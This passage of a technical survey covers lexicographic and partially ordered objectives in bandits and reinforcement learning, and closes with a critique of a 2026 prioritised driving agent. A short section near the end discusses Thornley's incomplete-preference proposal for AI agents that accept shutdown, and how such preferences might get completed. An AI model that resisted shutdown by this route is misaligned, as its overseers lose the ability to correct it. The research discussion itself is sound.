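| Separate arms | Λᵢ√(nT) | n arms, T rounds |
| Linear rewards, baseline met in total | Λᵢd√T + d²/α² | d features; α is the share of the baseline reward that the learner may lose |
| Linear rewards, baseline met every round | Λᵢd^(3/2)√T + d/α³ | As above |
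| Matrix arms | Λᵢ√m(d₁ + d₂)r√T | m objectives, d₁ × d₂ matrices, rank at most r |
| Linear reinforcement learning | ΛᵢdH²√K | K episodes of H steps |

Regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds or episodes in every row, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Λ₁ is always 1, so λ doesn't weaken the bound for the top objective, but it can make the bounds for lower objectives much weaker. In the lane case Λ₄ is 4, so the bound for progress is four times the bound for safety. If driving into the obstacle earned 40 for progress instead of 4, λ would have to be 37 and Λ₄ would be 52,060. For the two routes in the objection to strict priority, λ must be at least 500 million if the riskier route makes 50 more units of progress. The bounds are therefore of little use in the cases where strict priority seems least reasonable.

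The reinforcement-learning bound also assumes that the linear model is right. If the model is off by ε, the bound gains a term proportional to ε times the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode may never fall to zero. For bandits with linear rewards, the algorithm in *Multiple Trade-Offs* has a priority-free regret of about d√T. *Multiobjective Lipschitz Bandits under Lexicographic Ordering* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) allows infinitely many arms, with regret that grows as T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where z is larger when more arms are close to the best.

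Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization*, object that people usually trade objectives off against each other. A diner who puts cost first may still prefer a good meal for $10 to a poor one for $9.50. Their learner estimates how much weight each user gives each objective, and they regard lexicographic preferences as a special case. But the weights needed to enforce strict priorities depend on the differences between the arms' rewards, which are unknown at the start.

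### Mixed priorities and the Pareto gap

All the lexicographic results rely on a complete ranking of the objectives. *Hierarchize Pareto Dominance in Multi-Objective Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cheng, Xue and colleagues, 2024) allows two kinds of incomplete ranking. *Priority chains* are separate rankings with no priority between them, like the deadlines and prices of the contractor's two clients. *Priority levels* are strict levels like those in the lane case.

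A single number with infinitely small parts can represent each chain's rewards. Each objective counts for infinitely less than the one ranked above it, so lower objectives can't outweigh higher ones. Comparing these numbers chain by chain gives the same result as rulebook dominance. The learners test every arm until its estimates are precise enough, then filter the arms. With n arms, d features and T rounds, regret at each level grows roughly as (dnT)^(2/3) for chains and (dT)^(2/3) for levels.

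In simulations with five objectives in two chains, a method that ignored the priorities had almost linear regret, so it hardly improved with experience. A method that used only the first objective of each chain did well on those objectives and poorly on the rest.

The learner for priority levels departs from rulebook dominance by treating incomparable actions as tied. At each level, it keeps every arm that no other remaining arm Pareto dominates, then compares all of them on the next level. In the lane case, passing within the lane and the three crossing routes all survive the middle level, and comparing them on progress then eliminates the three crossing routes. Rulebook dominance would eliminate only crossing widely from these four.

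For objectives without priorities, researchers usually measure regret by the *Pareto gap*, the smallest amount one must add to each of an arm's rewards so that no other arm dominates it. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, point out a flaw in this measure. An arm that earns (1, 0) is worse than one that earns (1, 1), but adding any positive amount to both of the worse arm's rewards raises its first reward above 1, so the other arm no longer dominates it. Its Pareto gap is therefore zero, and a learner that always chose it would have no Pareto regret.

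Guan and Xu show that keeping Pareto regret low is no harder than learning with a single objective. Their learner finds the objective on which the best arm is easiest to identify and commits to that arm. If the best arm leads by 0.001 on one objective and by 1 on another, the regret depends on the lead of 1. They assume that every arm with the highest reward on some objective is undominated, which excludes cases like (1, 0).

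The result may have more to do with how Pareto regret is defined than with how hard the learning is, since a learner can keep Pareto regret low by considering only one objective. With ranked objectives, such a learner could choose the most comfortable path regardless of its safety. Guan and Xu report that their learner had lower Pareto regret than earlier methods on Spotify music data, by a factor of at least 111, but it sometimes did worse on a measure of fairness.

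The measure is hard to fix because its flaw comes from the same problem as ties in lexicographic bandits. An arm with rewards (1.000001, 0) is undominated, so its gap should be zero. If the gap changes smoothly with the rewards, it must then be zero for (1, 0) too. A measure that penalises (1, 0) has to jump between two arms that differ by a millionth on one objective, and a learner would need an enormous number of trials to tell them apart.

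## From comparing actions to choosing policies

Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, with two objectives that are unranked against each other. At step one it can earn (3, 0) or (0, 2), and at step two (2, 0) or (0, 3). Neither option dominates the other at either step, so an agent that compares only immediate rewards may take any of four paths:

| Step one | Step two | Total |
|---|---|---|
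| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 5) |

The third path earns less than the second on both objectives, although each of its choices is undominated. The agent gives up 3 units of the first objective for 2 of the second, then gives up 3 units of the second for 2 of the first.

### Dominance between policies

Comparing whole policies avoids this mistake. From a given starting state, each policy has a vector of expected returns, one per objective. One policy dominates another if its vector dominates the other's under the priorities, and indifference and incomparability are defined in the same way. The earlier proofs apply unchanged because they hold for any vectors.

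An undominated policy never leads to a dominated continuation. If an agent can reach a state from which a better continuation exists, switching to it changes the policy's return by a positive multiple of the difference between the continuations. This preserves the sign of the difference in each objective, so the new policy dominates the old one. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last step and discard dominated continuations. But it can't keep just one undominated continuation per state, because the right one may depend on earlier choices. In the example, both step-two options give an undominated policy after (3, 0), but only (0, 3) does after (0, 2).

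The number of undominated totals a planner must keep can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the first step offers (1, 0) or (0, 1), the second (2, 0) or (0, 2), the third (4, 0) or (0, 4), and so on. Every path has a different total, and the two entries of each total add up to the same number, so no path dominates another. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 undominated totals. Under a complete ranking with no slack, a planner needs to store only one best vector per state.

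Whether a policy is undominated can also depend on whether the agent may choose between policies at random. If three policies have expected returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), none dominates another. Choosing between the first two with a fair coin gives an expected return of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third.

### Lexicographically best policies

For completely ranked objectives, Skalse and colleagues define the near-best policies by a series of nested sets. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π on objective i, and let εᵢ be the slack on that objective. Π₀ contains every policy, and

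Πᵢ = the policies π in Πᵢ₋₁ whose Jᵢ(π) is within εᵢ of the best in Πᵢ₋₁.

With no slack, the last set contains exactly the lexicographically optimal policies. In the two-step example, suppose the first objective ranks higher and has a slack of 3. The best path earns 5 on it, so the paths that earn at least 2 remain, with totals of (5, 0), (3, 3) and (2, 2). The path with total (3, 3) is then chosen because it earns the most on the second objective.

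Listing every policy is rarely possible, so their value-based algorithm filters actions in each state instead. For each objective i it learns a table Qᵢ(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and continuing well afterwards. Each round has four steps:

1. Filter the actions in stages, as described earlier, using the current estimates and a slack of τ on each objective.
2. Pick an action at random from the survivors. Occasionally, and less often as time passes, pick from all the actions instead.
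3. Observe the reward vector and the next state s′.
4. For each objective i, move Qᵢ(s, a) part of the way towards rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′), where the maximum covers only the actions that survive the filter for every objective above i.

Without the restriction in step 4, the estimate for progress would be based on the agent later taking fast, unsafe actions that the safety filter will remove.

An optimal policy is guaranteed only when τ is very small. For a larger τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the return on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ) below that of a lexicographically optimal policy. With τ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 10. The guarantees apply only to the policy the agent finally learns, so the agent may behave unsafely while learning.

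### Slack in each state and in total

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, let the designer set the total acceptable loss δ on an objective. Their planner, which knows the transition probabilities, solves the most important objective first. It then keeps only the actions in each state that are within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best, solves the next objective using those actions, and continues down the ranking. If the agent gives up η at every step, its total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

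An example with two states, "on the road" and "home", shows that the loss can really be this large. Arriving home ranks above comfort, and γ is 0.9. On the road, the agent has two actions:

| Action | Arrival reward | Comfort reward | Next state | Estimated arrival return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1 | 0 | Home | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | On the road | 0.9 |

Waiting has an estimate of 0.9 because the calculation assumes that the agent will drive at the next step. With a slack of 0.1 in each state, waiting passes the arrival filter and is then chosen for its comfort. But the agent is still in the same state at the next step, so it waits again and never gets home. Its loss on arrival is 1, which equals 0.1/(1 − 0.9).

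If the designer accepts a total loss of 0.5, the slack in each state is 0.05, and the agent drives home at once. Waiting six times before driving would lose only 0.47, but a policy that depends only on the state can't track how many times the agent has waited. It could instead wait with probability 10/11 at every step, which loses the full 0.5. Filtering doesn't find this policy because it evaluates actions one at a time.

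The two-step example has the same problem. A slack of 3 at each step leads to (0, 5), which loses 5 on the more important objective. Splitting a total slack of 3 into 1.5 per step leads to (5, 0), which uses none of the slack. Neither setting leads to (3, 3), which the nested sets select.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that slacks small enough for the guarantee to hold are generally too tight to express what users want. They cite another group that ignored the limit and found the resulting algorithm useful in practice.

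### Priorities that change with the state

Wray and colleagues' *lexicographic MDP* also allows the priorities to depend on the state. Their example is a car that can drive itself only on main roads. Travel time comes first when the driver is attentive, but reducing the effort of driving comes first when the driver is tired. On real road maps of parts of ten American cities, with a slack of 10 seconds, the planner sent attentive drivers along direct routes and tired drivers along longer routes where the car could drive itself.

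Planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. A graphics processor cut the time for the New York map from about 16,200 seconds to 526. The proof that the algorithm converges assumes that the groups of states with different priorities converge one after another. This assumption can hold when every route ends at a goal, but it may not hold in general.

Wray and colleagues also prove that their policies are Nash equilibria. If each group of states is a player in a game, no player can do better by changing only its own actions. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player. The two-step example becomes a prisoner's dilemma between the agent's two steps if the second objective has priority at step one and the first objective has priority at step two. The agent takes (0, 2) and then (2, 0), for a total of (2, 2), although (3, 3) was available.

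(2, 2) does not maximize any weighted sum with positive weights. Wray and colleagues prove that maximizing a weighted sum can fail to produce the policies their model selects, and take this to show that the model offers something new. In this case, though, rejecting the policy is correct. A designer who lets priorities vary by state should therefore check the final policy's expected returns against those of other policies.

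### Why thresholds break the Bellman equation

A *threshold* is a fixed standard, such as arriving within 30 minutes, whereas slack is relative to the best achievable result, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. In Tercan and Prabhu's setting, all returns above an objective's threshold count as equal, so policies that exceed it are compared on lower-ranked objectives.

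Most planning and learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. This assumes that the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Strict priorities meet this condition, because adding the same earlier rewards to two continuations leaves the differences between them unchanged.

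When an objective has a threshold, the best choice in a state can depend on the reward already earned. Suppose safety has a threshold of 10, and two continuations earn (8, 0) and (5, 10) on safety and progress. An agent with no safety reward so far can't reach the threshold, so it takes the first continuation, which is safer. An agent in the same state that has already earned 5 on safety would reach a total of 13 or 10. Both totals meet the threshold, so it takes the second continuation, which earns more progress.

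Shakerinava and colleagues give a related reason why maximising one reward subject to a limit on another is harder than following strict priorities. Strict priorities violate only the continuity axiom, but limits also violate the independence axiom.

A planner can restore the Bellman equation by including the rewards collected so far in the state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does something similar for an objective that counts only the largest cost along a route. Its algorithm adds the largest cost so far to the state and then solves the objectives in order, with a small slack. The drawback is that adding this information multiplies the number of states, so a planner with 1,000 states and 100 possible amounts has to handle 100,000 combinations.

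When a threshold applies to an *expected* total, the right choice in one situation can depend on what would have happened in another. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which choices the agent will face, and expected safety must be at least 5. If tails would have guaranteed 10, the agent can earn 0 after heads, but if tails would have guaranteed 0, it must earn at least 10 after heads.

*Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning* applies thresholds to the learned values of actions in each state. Peter Vamplew and colleagues showed that it can fail when the thresholded objective gives rewards before the end of an episode, because the learned values don't include rewards already received. Tercan and Prabhu found that it can also fail when the top objective gives a reward only at the goal and the lower objective gives the agent no reason to reach it.

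They demonstrate this in a maze where the agent should make a four-move detour around bad tiles. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the best moves have values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, counting back from the goal. Only the last move meets a threshold of 1, so everywhere else the agent takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move that keeps the goal within reach has a value of 1, so all of them meet the threshold and the agent may never reach the goal.

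The method is still in use. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes agents trained to follow explicit norms. In one version, the agent keeps every action whose value meets the threshold, or the best action if none does. The paper describes this version as more controversial than strict lexicographic selection because the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

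### Changing the policy directly

Tercan and Prabhu avoid the Bellman equation by adjusting the policy itself. A *policy gradient* method describes a policy by a list of numbers, its parameters, and changes them in small steps to raise the return from the starting state. A *gradient* is the direction of change that raises a return fastest. Their projection method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the return on each objective and its gradient.
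2. Take the most important objective that is still below its threshold, or the last objective if none is.
3. Bend its gradient, if necessary, until it makes an angle of at most 90° − Δ with the gradient of every higher objective.
4. Change the parameters in this direction, or stop if no such direction exists.

Suppose safety has met its threshold and has the gradient (1, 0), while progress has the gradient (−1, 1). Following the progress gradient would reduce safety. With Δ at zero, the method uses (0, 1), which has no effect on safety for an infinitely small step. A step of finite size can still reduce safety if the safety return curves downwards. With Δ at 10°, the direction becomes about (0.14, 0.80), which points slightly towards greater safety and so leaves a margin for that curvature.

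In a maze where the top objective was to avoid penalties, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the top objective was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. In a third task, the agent had to find the right fruit in a branching tree, judged by six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning failed. The projection method also failed with Δ at zero, but could succeed with larger values. The projection method can therefore solve problems that thresholded Q-learning fails on, but not reliably. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes returns without multiple peaks, which is unrealistic for the neural-network policies in these experiments.

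*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises this method and the policy-gradient version of Skalse and colleagues' algorithm for using thresholds that depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. Its own method also uses projections, but balances training between the objectives automatically.

Another approach uses existing methods for constrained problems. If an agent can meet several thresholds at once, their order of importance makes no difference. A program can therefore add the thresholds in order of priority until it can't meet them all, solving at most one constrained problem per objective.

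### Goals that are only partly ranked

The lexicographic methods all need a complete ranking. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) plans for a robot whose goals are places to reach, only some of which are ranked. In one example, the first action is certain to reach goal 1, and the second is certain to reach either goal 2 or goal 3, depending on chance. Goals 2 and 3 are both better than goal 1. A planner that looks for a single goal it can guarantee would choose the first action, although the second always turns out better.

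Their planner instead tracks the best goals the robot can guarantee from each state. A move is an *improvement* if one of the new best goals ranks above one of the old ones, and a *weakening* if the reverse holds. They look for strategies that never weaken the robot's position and lead to an improvement, with some probability or with certainty.

Their way of comparing finished routes has a flaw. One route beats another if at least one of its best goals ranks above one of the other's, and none of the other's best goals ranks above one of its own. Suppose a robot serves three customers. Each customer's full delivery ranks above that customer's partial delivery, but deliveries to different customers are not ranked against each other.

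| Route | Full delivery | Partial delivery |
|---|---|---|
| X | Customer 1 | Customer 3 |
| Y | Customer 2 | Customer 1 |
| Z | Customer 3 | Customer 2 |

X beats Y because of customer 1, Y beats Z because of customer 2, and Z beats X because of customer 3. The rule allows this cycle because it treats unranked goals as if they were tied, the same mistake Hedden found in versions of the Pareto principle.

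Later work compares policies by the probabilities of their outcomes. In *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) use *weak stochastic* dominance, in which one policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or one at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. They turn the problem into a multi-objective MDP and prove that the undominated policies are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones in that MDP.

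*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) allows three such orderings, and the choice between them can change whether one policy dominates another. Suppose a robot has two unranked goals. One policy achieves both goals half the time and neither otherwise. Another always achieves exactly one, with equal chances of each. Both policies have a 50% chance of achieving each goal, but only the first can achieve both, so it dominates under the weak ordering. The strong ordering also compares the chance of achieving at least one goal, which is 50% for the first policy and 100% for the second, so neither dominates. The strong ordering therefore suits a designer who wants to avoid complete failure.

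### Trading down through an incomparable option

In the lane case, suppose a chooser plans to pass within the lane, with a progress reward of 3. They can swap this plan for crossing the line, and then swap crossing for a slower pass with a progress reward of 2.9. Crossing is incomparable with both passes, so neither swap goes against a preference, but the chooser ends up with a worse version of the original plan.

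The main sequential argument against incomplete preferences is that they can expose someone to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves them paying for what they could have kept for free. Ruth Chang suggested a case of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops it in detail.

Gustafsson discusses a suggestion by Rabinowicz that helps explain what goes wrong. The first swap is an improvement if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and the second is an improvement if lane keeping ranks above clearance. Neither complete ranking supports both swaps, because the original pass beats the slower one under either.

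The chooser doesn't have to make the second swap, so the example alone doesn't prove that incomplete preferences lead to a loss. Gustafsson argues as follows:

1. It is irrational to end up with the slower pass when the faster one was free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be.
3. The second choice is not irrational, because the faster pass is no longer available and the chooser has no preference between what remains.
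4. So the first choice is irrational. It remains so even if the chooser later stops at crossing, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what happens afterwards.

So it seems a careful chooser should refuse the first swap. But Gustafsson constructs a series of four offers in which this caution guarantees a loss. The chooser starts with the pass that earns 3 and keeps it if they refuse all four offers, but must stop at the first offer they accept.

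| Offer | Action | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pass within the lane | 2.9 |
| Second | Pass within the lane | 2.8 |
| Third | Cross the line | 2 |
| Fourth | Cross the line | 1.9 |

The chooser can reason backwards from the fourth offer, which it might accept or refuse because the options are incomparable. Refusing the third offer therefore risks crossing with 1.9 instead of 2 and can't lead to anything better than crossing with 2, so a cautious chooser accepts it. The second offer is then a choice between passing with 2.8 and crossing with 2, and the chooser might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks passing with 2.8 instead of 2.9 and can't lead to anything better, so the cautious chooser accepts 2.9, although refusing every offer would have kept 3.

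The caution is the weak point, because the chooser gives up 0.1 to avoid a later mistake that they could avoid just by refusing every offer. The main dispute is whether they can rely on themselves to refuse.

### Remember, commit or complete

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that the chooser remember the options they turned down and never pick anything worse than one of them. Someone who has given up the original pass for crossing would then refuse the slower pass. In the series of four offers, the chooser would never refuse passing with 2.9 and then accept passing with 2.8, or refuse crossing with 2 and then accept crossing with 1.9.

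Thornley proves that this rule never requires acting against a preference, provided that strict preference is transitive and the chooser foresees all the offers. Suppose the chooser gave up A to choose between B and C. At least one of B and C must be not worse than A, or the chooser would have kept A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires C. This could go against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and we have already ruled out both options being worse than A.

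Gustafsson objects that a rejected option is a sunk cost, so once the faster pass is gone, only the remaining options should matter. This principle is reasonable for judging a person's choice at that moment, but it has less force for a designer, who can program an agent to keep a record of rejected options and avoid dominated results. Another objection is that refusing the slower pass amounts to preferring crossing, but the refusal depends on the agent's history. The same agent could accept either option if it had never turned down the faster pass.

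The rule also fixes the two-step example. After taking (0, 2), the agent can reach totals of (2, 2) or (0, 5), which are incomparable. To choose between them, it has to remember both its rewards so far and that it passed up (3, 3), which rules out (2, 2).

A chooser could instead commit to a whole plan at the start, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. An agent that compares totals and commits to (3, 3) can't end up with (2, 2). *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) notes that the Bellman principle no longer holds for choosers who let rejected possibilities affect later decisions. It proposes computable versions of resolute choice based on cooperation between a person's successive selves.

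Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* combines planning with memory. At each point, the chooser picks an acceptable plan that no previously available plan dominates. Petersen proves that this rule avoids dominated results when the chooser knows all the offers, and extends the proof to chance events. Seamus Bradley also defends incomplete preferences in *Pick the sugar*, using a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari.

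These rules are of interest partly because of Thornley's proposal for AI agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences, so it could fail if repeated choices gradually completed them. Petersen replies that picking a plan doesn't create a preference for it. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both directions were acceptable at the start. Petersen also proves a limit on how far the preferences can become complete in practice if unforeseen options appear later.

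One objection, raised in a comment on Petersen's article, is that the agent completes its preferences at the first moment, when it picks a plan, and acts on them from then on. This hardly matters in the lane case, where the designer accepts any undominated plan, but it matters more for shutdown, where the arbitrary first choice could determine whether the button gets pressed.

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replies that they considered only a short-sighted rule, under which an agent refuses any trade that is worse by one of its rankings. Such an agent would refuse to swap passing for crossing even if it could then swap crossing for a faster pass. An agent that looks ahead can accept both swaps without completing its preferences.

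A fixed complete ranking with no thresholds or slack restores the Bellman equation and removes the need to remember rejected options, but it can exclude good policies. In the two-step example, ranking the first objective higher selects (5, 0) and ranking the second higher selects (0, 5), so neither ranking selects (3, 3). A designer who wants (3, 3) has to merge the objectives, for instance with equal weights, or leave them unranked and compare whole policies.

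## A driving agent built on the three relations

The agent that Abouelazm and colleagues trained in 2026 has to handle priorities, tolerances, random returns and repeated choices together. Its five objectives, from highest priority to lowest, are safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The problem is modelled as an MOMDP with a preorder on the objectives. The agent compares actions by their estimated returns, so later rewards count too.

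The agent receives a camera image, laser measurements of its surroundings, its own speed and acceleration, and a navigation command. A neural network turns these into one shared description of the scene. Five output branches, called *heads*, then each estimate the returns for one objective. An action is a target speed and a sideways distance from the centre of the lane, which a conventional planner turns into a path.

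Each head estimates *quantiles* of the return, such as the 10% quantile, which the return has a 10% chance of falling below. The agent learns them with an existing method, the implicit quantile network (IQN). The version with priorities is called Pr-IQN.

### The algorithm on three actions

The algorithm takes the objectives in an order that puts each one after everything ranked above it. For every pair of actions, it records whether the first is ahead, the second is ahead, both or neither. At each objective it does the following:

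1. Copy the records from the objectives directly above.
2. Compare the actions on the current objective, but only in pairs where neither is ahead yet.
3. Treat a pair as incomparable if each action is ahead of the other somewhere.
4. Start from the actions that survived above, and drop any that another survivor beats. Incomparable actions don't eliminate each other.

Take three actions from the lane case with exact rewards and no tolerance:

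| Objective | Passing and crossing | Passing and crossing widely | Crossing and crossing widely | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | All three |
| Lane keeping | Passing ahead | Passing ahead | Undecided | Passing |
| Clearance | Crossing ahead | Crossing widely ahead | Undecided | Crossing, crossing widely |
| Progress | Incomparable | Incomparable | Crossing ahead | Passing, crossing |

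At the progress step, the algorithm combines the records from lane keeping and clearance. These records conflict for the first two pairs, so the higher progress of passing makes no difference. Progress decides only the third pair, which is still undecided.

### Which dominance the algorithm computes

An objective can add to a pair's record only if the two actions tie on every objective ranked above it. The final record therefore contains exactly the top-ranked differences, and one action dominates another if it is ahead on all of them. This is rulebook dominance, which Censi and colleagues defined, although the 2026 paper words its definition as single-winner dominance.

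In the example of the contractor with two clients, schedule x meets both deadlines and schedule z has the better price for both clients. Each client's chain of objectives records x as ahead of z, and neither records the reverse. When a hierarchy ends in several lowest objectives, Abouelazm and colleagues add an artificial objective below them all to combine the results. At that added objective, x eliminates z, whereas both schedules would remain under the written definition.

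The step that merges surviving sets is less clear, because the paper describes it only in words. Suppose a fourth path in the lane case straddles the line and earns 0.5 on both lane keeping and clearance. Passing eliminates it on lane keeping, and crossing eliminates it on clearance, but rulebook dominance would keep it because it is incomparable with both. The merging step loses this path if it starts from the actions that survived at least one of the two objectives. It keeps the path if it starts from all the actions and drops only those that another action beats without conflict. The published listing passes only the surviving sets to this step, which suggests that the path is lost.

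### What the tolerance changes

The agent applies a tolerance when it compares each pair of actions on each objective. This can create cycles, but the surviving sets avoid them when the ranking is complete. At the first objective, any action that trails the best score by more than the tolerance drops out. The survivors are all within the tolerance of the best score, so they are within the tolerance of one another, and every pair among them is undecided. The same argument applies to each later objective in the ranking.

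Under a complete ranking, the algorithm gives the same result as filtering in stages with the slack set to the tolerance. The records of pairs don't affect the result. Abouelazm and colleagues call an earlier agent's sequential filtering of actions error-prone, but their own algorithm is equivalent to it in their main experiment.

With unranked objectives, the records do matter, and the tolerance can again cause problems. Suppose three actions earn (0.3, 0, 0.15), (0, 0.15, 0.3) and (0.15, 0.3, 0) on three unranked objectives, with a tolerance of 0.2 on each. The first action beats the second because it leads by 0.3 on one objective and trails by only 0.15 on each of the others, which counts as a tie. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Without a tolerance, all three would be incomparable. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues note that a rulebook's preorder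 prevents cyclic preferences, but with a tolerance the relation is no longer a preorder, so this cycle can occur.

Abouelazm and colleagues state that every surviving set is guaranteed to contain at least one action. In this example, that holds if the merger removes the beaten actions one at a time, although the order determines which action is left. Removing them all at once would leave none. Two unranked objectives can't produce such a cycle by themselves, so the problem doesn't arise in the paper's driving hierarchies.

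### Training targets and the random choice

The priorities also affect what the heads learn. Much like Skalse and colleagues' algorithm, Pr-IQN updates the estimate for objective i using only the next actions that survive at objective i. Suppose the next situation is the lane case and γ is 0.9. Without the restriction, the progress head's update would use the value of driving into the obstacle and add 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the current reward. With the restriction, it uses the value of the best surviving action, passing within the lane, and adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

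The agent picks uniformly at random from the actions that survive the last objective. However, each head's estimate is calculated as if the next action will be the best survivor for that head's own objective, and this can be a different action for each head. Consider the earlier two-step example, where the agent earns (3, 0) or (0, 2) and then (2, 0) or (0, 3), with the objectives unranked. For the first option, one head adds the 2 from (2, 0) and the other adds the 3 from (0, 3), which gives a combined estimate of (5, 3) that no policy can earn. The second option gets an estimate of (2, 5), so the two options look incomparable and the agent picks one at random. It picks at random again at the second step, so it has a 25% chance of ending with (2, 2), although (3, 3) was available.

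Under a complete ranking, the mismatch is smaller. The agent's action falls short of what each head assumed by no more than the tolerance, although these shortfalls can add up over many steps.

### What quantile dominance measures

Abouelazm and colleagues criticise methods that reduce a distribution to one statistic, and propose *quantile dominance* as a way to compare whole distributions. They first normalise the quantile estimates for each objective by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Let Zₖ(a) be the kth of K normalised quantiles for action a. The calculation then has three parts:

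- The ideal value at each quantile is the highest that any action reaches there: Zₖ* = max Zₖ(a) over all actions a.
- An action's score is minus its average distance from the ideal: score(a) = −(1/K) Σ |Zₖ(a) − Zₖ*|.
- The quantile dominance of a over b is QD(a, b) = score(a) − score(b).

Action a beats b on the objective if QD(a, b) exceeds the tolerance.

This formula simplifies. No action can be above the ideal, because the ideal is the maximum, so |Zₖ(a) − Zₖ*| is just Zₖ* − Zₖ(a). The score is therefore the average of a's quantiles minus the average of the ideal ones. The ideal average is the same for every action and cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

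QD(a, b) = average of Zₖ(a) − average of Zₖ(b).

If the normalisation uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole objective, this is the difference between the average unnormalised quantiles, divided by that standard deviation. The agent samples its quantiles evenly between 0% and 100%, so their average estimates the expected return. Quantile dominance then compares expected returns, measured in standard deviations.

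For instance, suppose one action always has a safety return of −0.1, while another has a return of 0 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. With ten quantiles, the ideal is 0 at nine of them and −0.1 at the lowest. The first action is 0.1 below the ideal at nine quantiles, and the second is 0.9 below it at one. Both have an average distance of 0.09, so quantile dominance treats them as equal at any tolerance, even if the designer wants to avoid rare, severe outcomes.

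The agent therefore compares actions by their averages, and the claim that it compares whole distributions is misleading. The network does learn the distributions, which may make its averages more accurate, but their shape doesn't affect which of two actions wins. A different normalisation wouldn't restore the ideal's role. Normalising each quantile separately would still produce a difference of averages, with some quantiles weighted more than others. If each action were normalised separately, every action would have an average of zero, so they would always tie.

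The normalisation also affects what the tolerance means. Suppose the standard deviation comes from the actions currently available, and the only two actions have safety returns of −0.0010 and −0.0011 with certainty. Their normalised values are 1 and −1, which differ by ten times the tolerance of 0.2, so a trivial difference in safety decides the choice, which the tolerance was supposed to prevent. Returns of −0.1 and −0.2 also differ by 2 after normalisation when they are the only options, but if a third action has a return of −10, they differ by only about 0.02, which is within the tolerance. A scale fixed in advance would avoid both problems.

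### The driving experiment

Abouelazm and colleagues trained and tested their agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agents had to cross intersections without traffic lights or other right-of-way signals. The parked obstacles and traffic varied during training, and the tests used one T-junction and two four-way intersections that the agents had not encountered. Traffic density was the number of active road users divided by the maximum allowed. The researchers trained each agent three times from different random seeds and tested each trained version three times.

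The two main baselines learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards. One was an ordinary IQN. The other, an ensemble, had as many heads as Pr-IQN, to check whether the larger network alone explained any gain. The best Pr-IQN agent had a complete ranking, a tolerance of 0.2 and priorities in training. The table gives each mean and standard deviation as a share of test drives:

| Agent | Result | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
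|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN | Success | 0.737 ± 0.084 | 0.513 ± 0.156 | 0.434 ± 0.177 |
| IQN | Collision | 0.248 ± 0.082 | 0.472 ± 0.149 | 0.538 ± 0.163 |
| Ensemble | Success | 0.704 ± 0.160 | 0.532 ± 0.184 | 0.498 ± 0.164 |
| Ensemble | Collision | 0.272 ± 0.145 | 0.451 ± 0.171 | 0.485 ± 0.156 |
| Best Pr-IQN | Success | 0.816 ± 0.030 | 0.679 ± 0.032 | 0.637 ± 0.043 |
| Best Pr-IQN | Collision | 0.175 ± 0.029 | 0.314 ± 0.030 | 0.353 ± 0.045 |

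The best agent had more successes and fewer collisions than both baselines at every density, and its results varied much less. It covered more of its route, 69% at full density compared with 56% for IQN. Its safety, risk and lane-keeping rewards were also better, and its safety loss was up to 61% smaller than IQN's. The paper doesn't report rewards for comfort, the lowest-ranked objective, so it is unknown whether the agent did worse on it.

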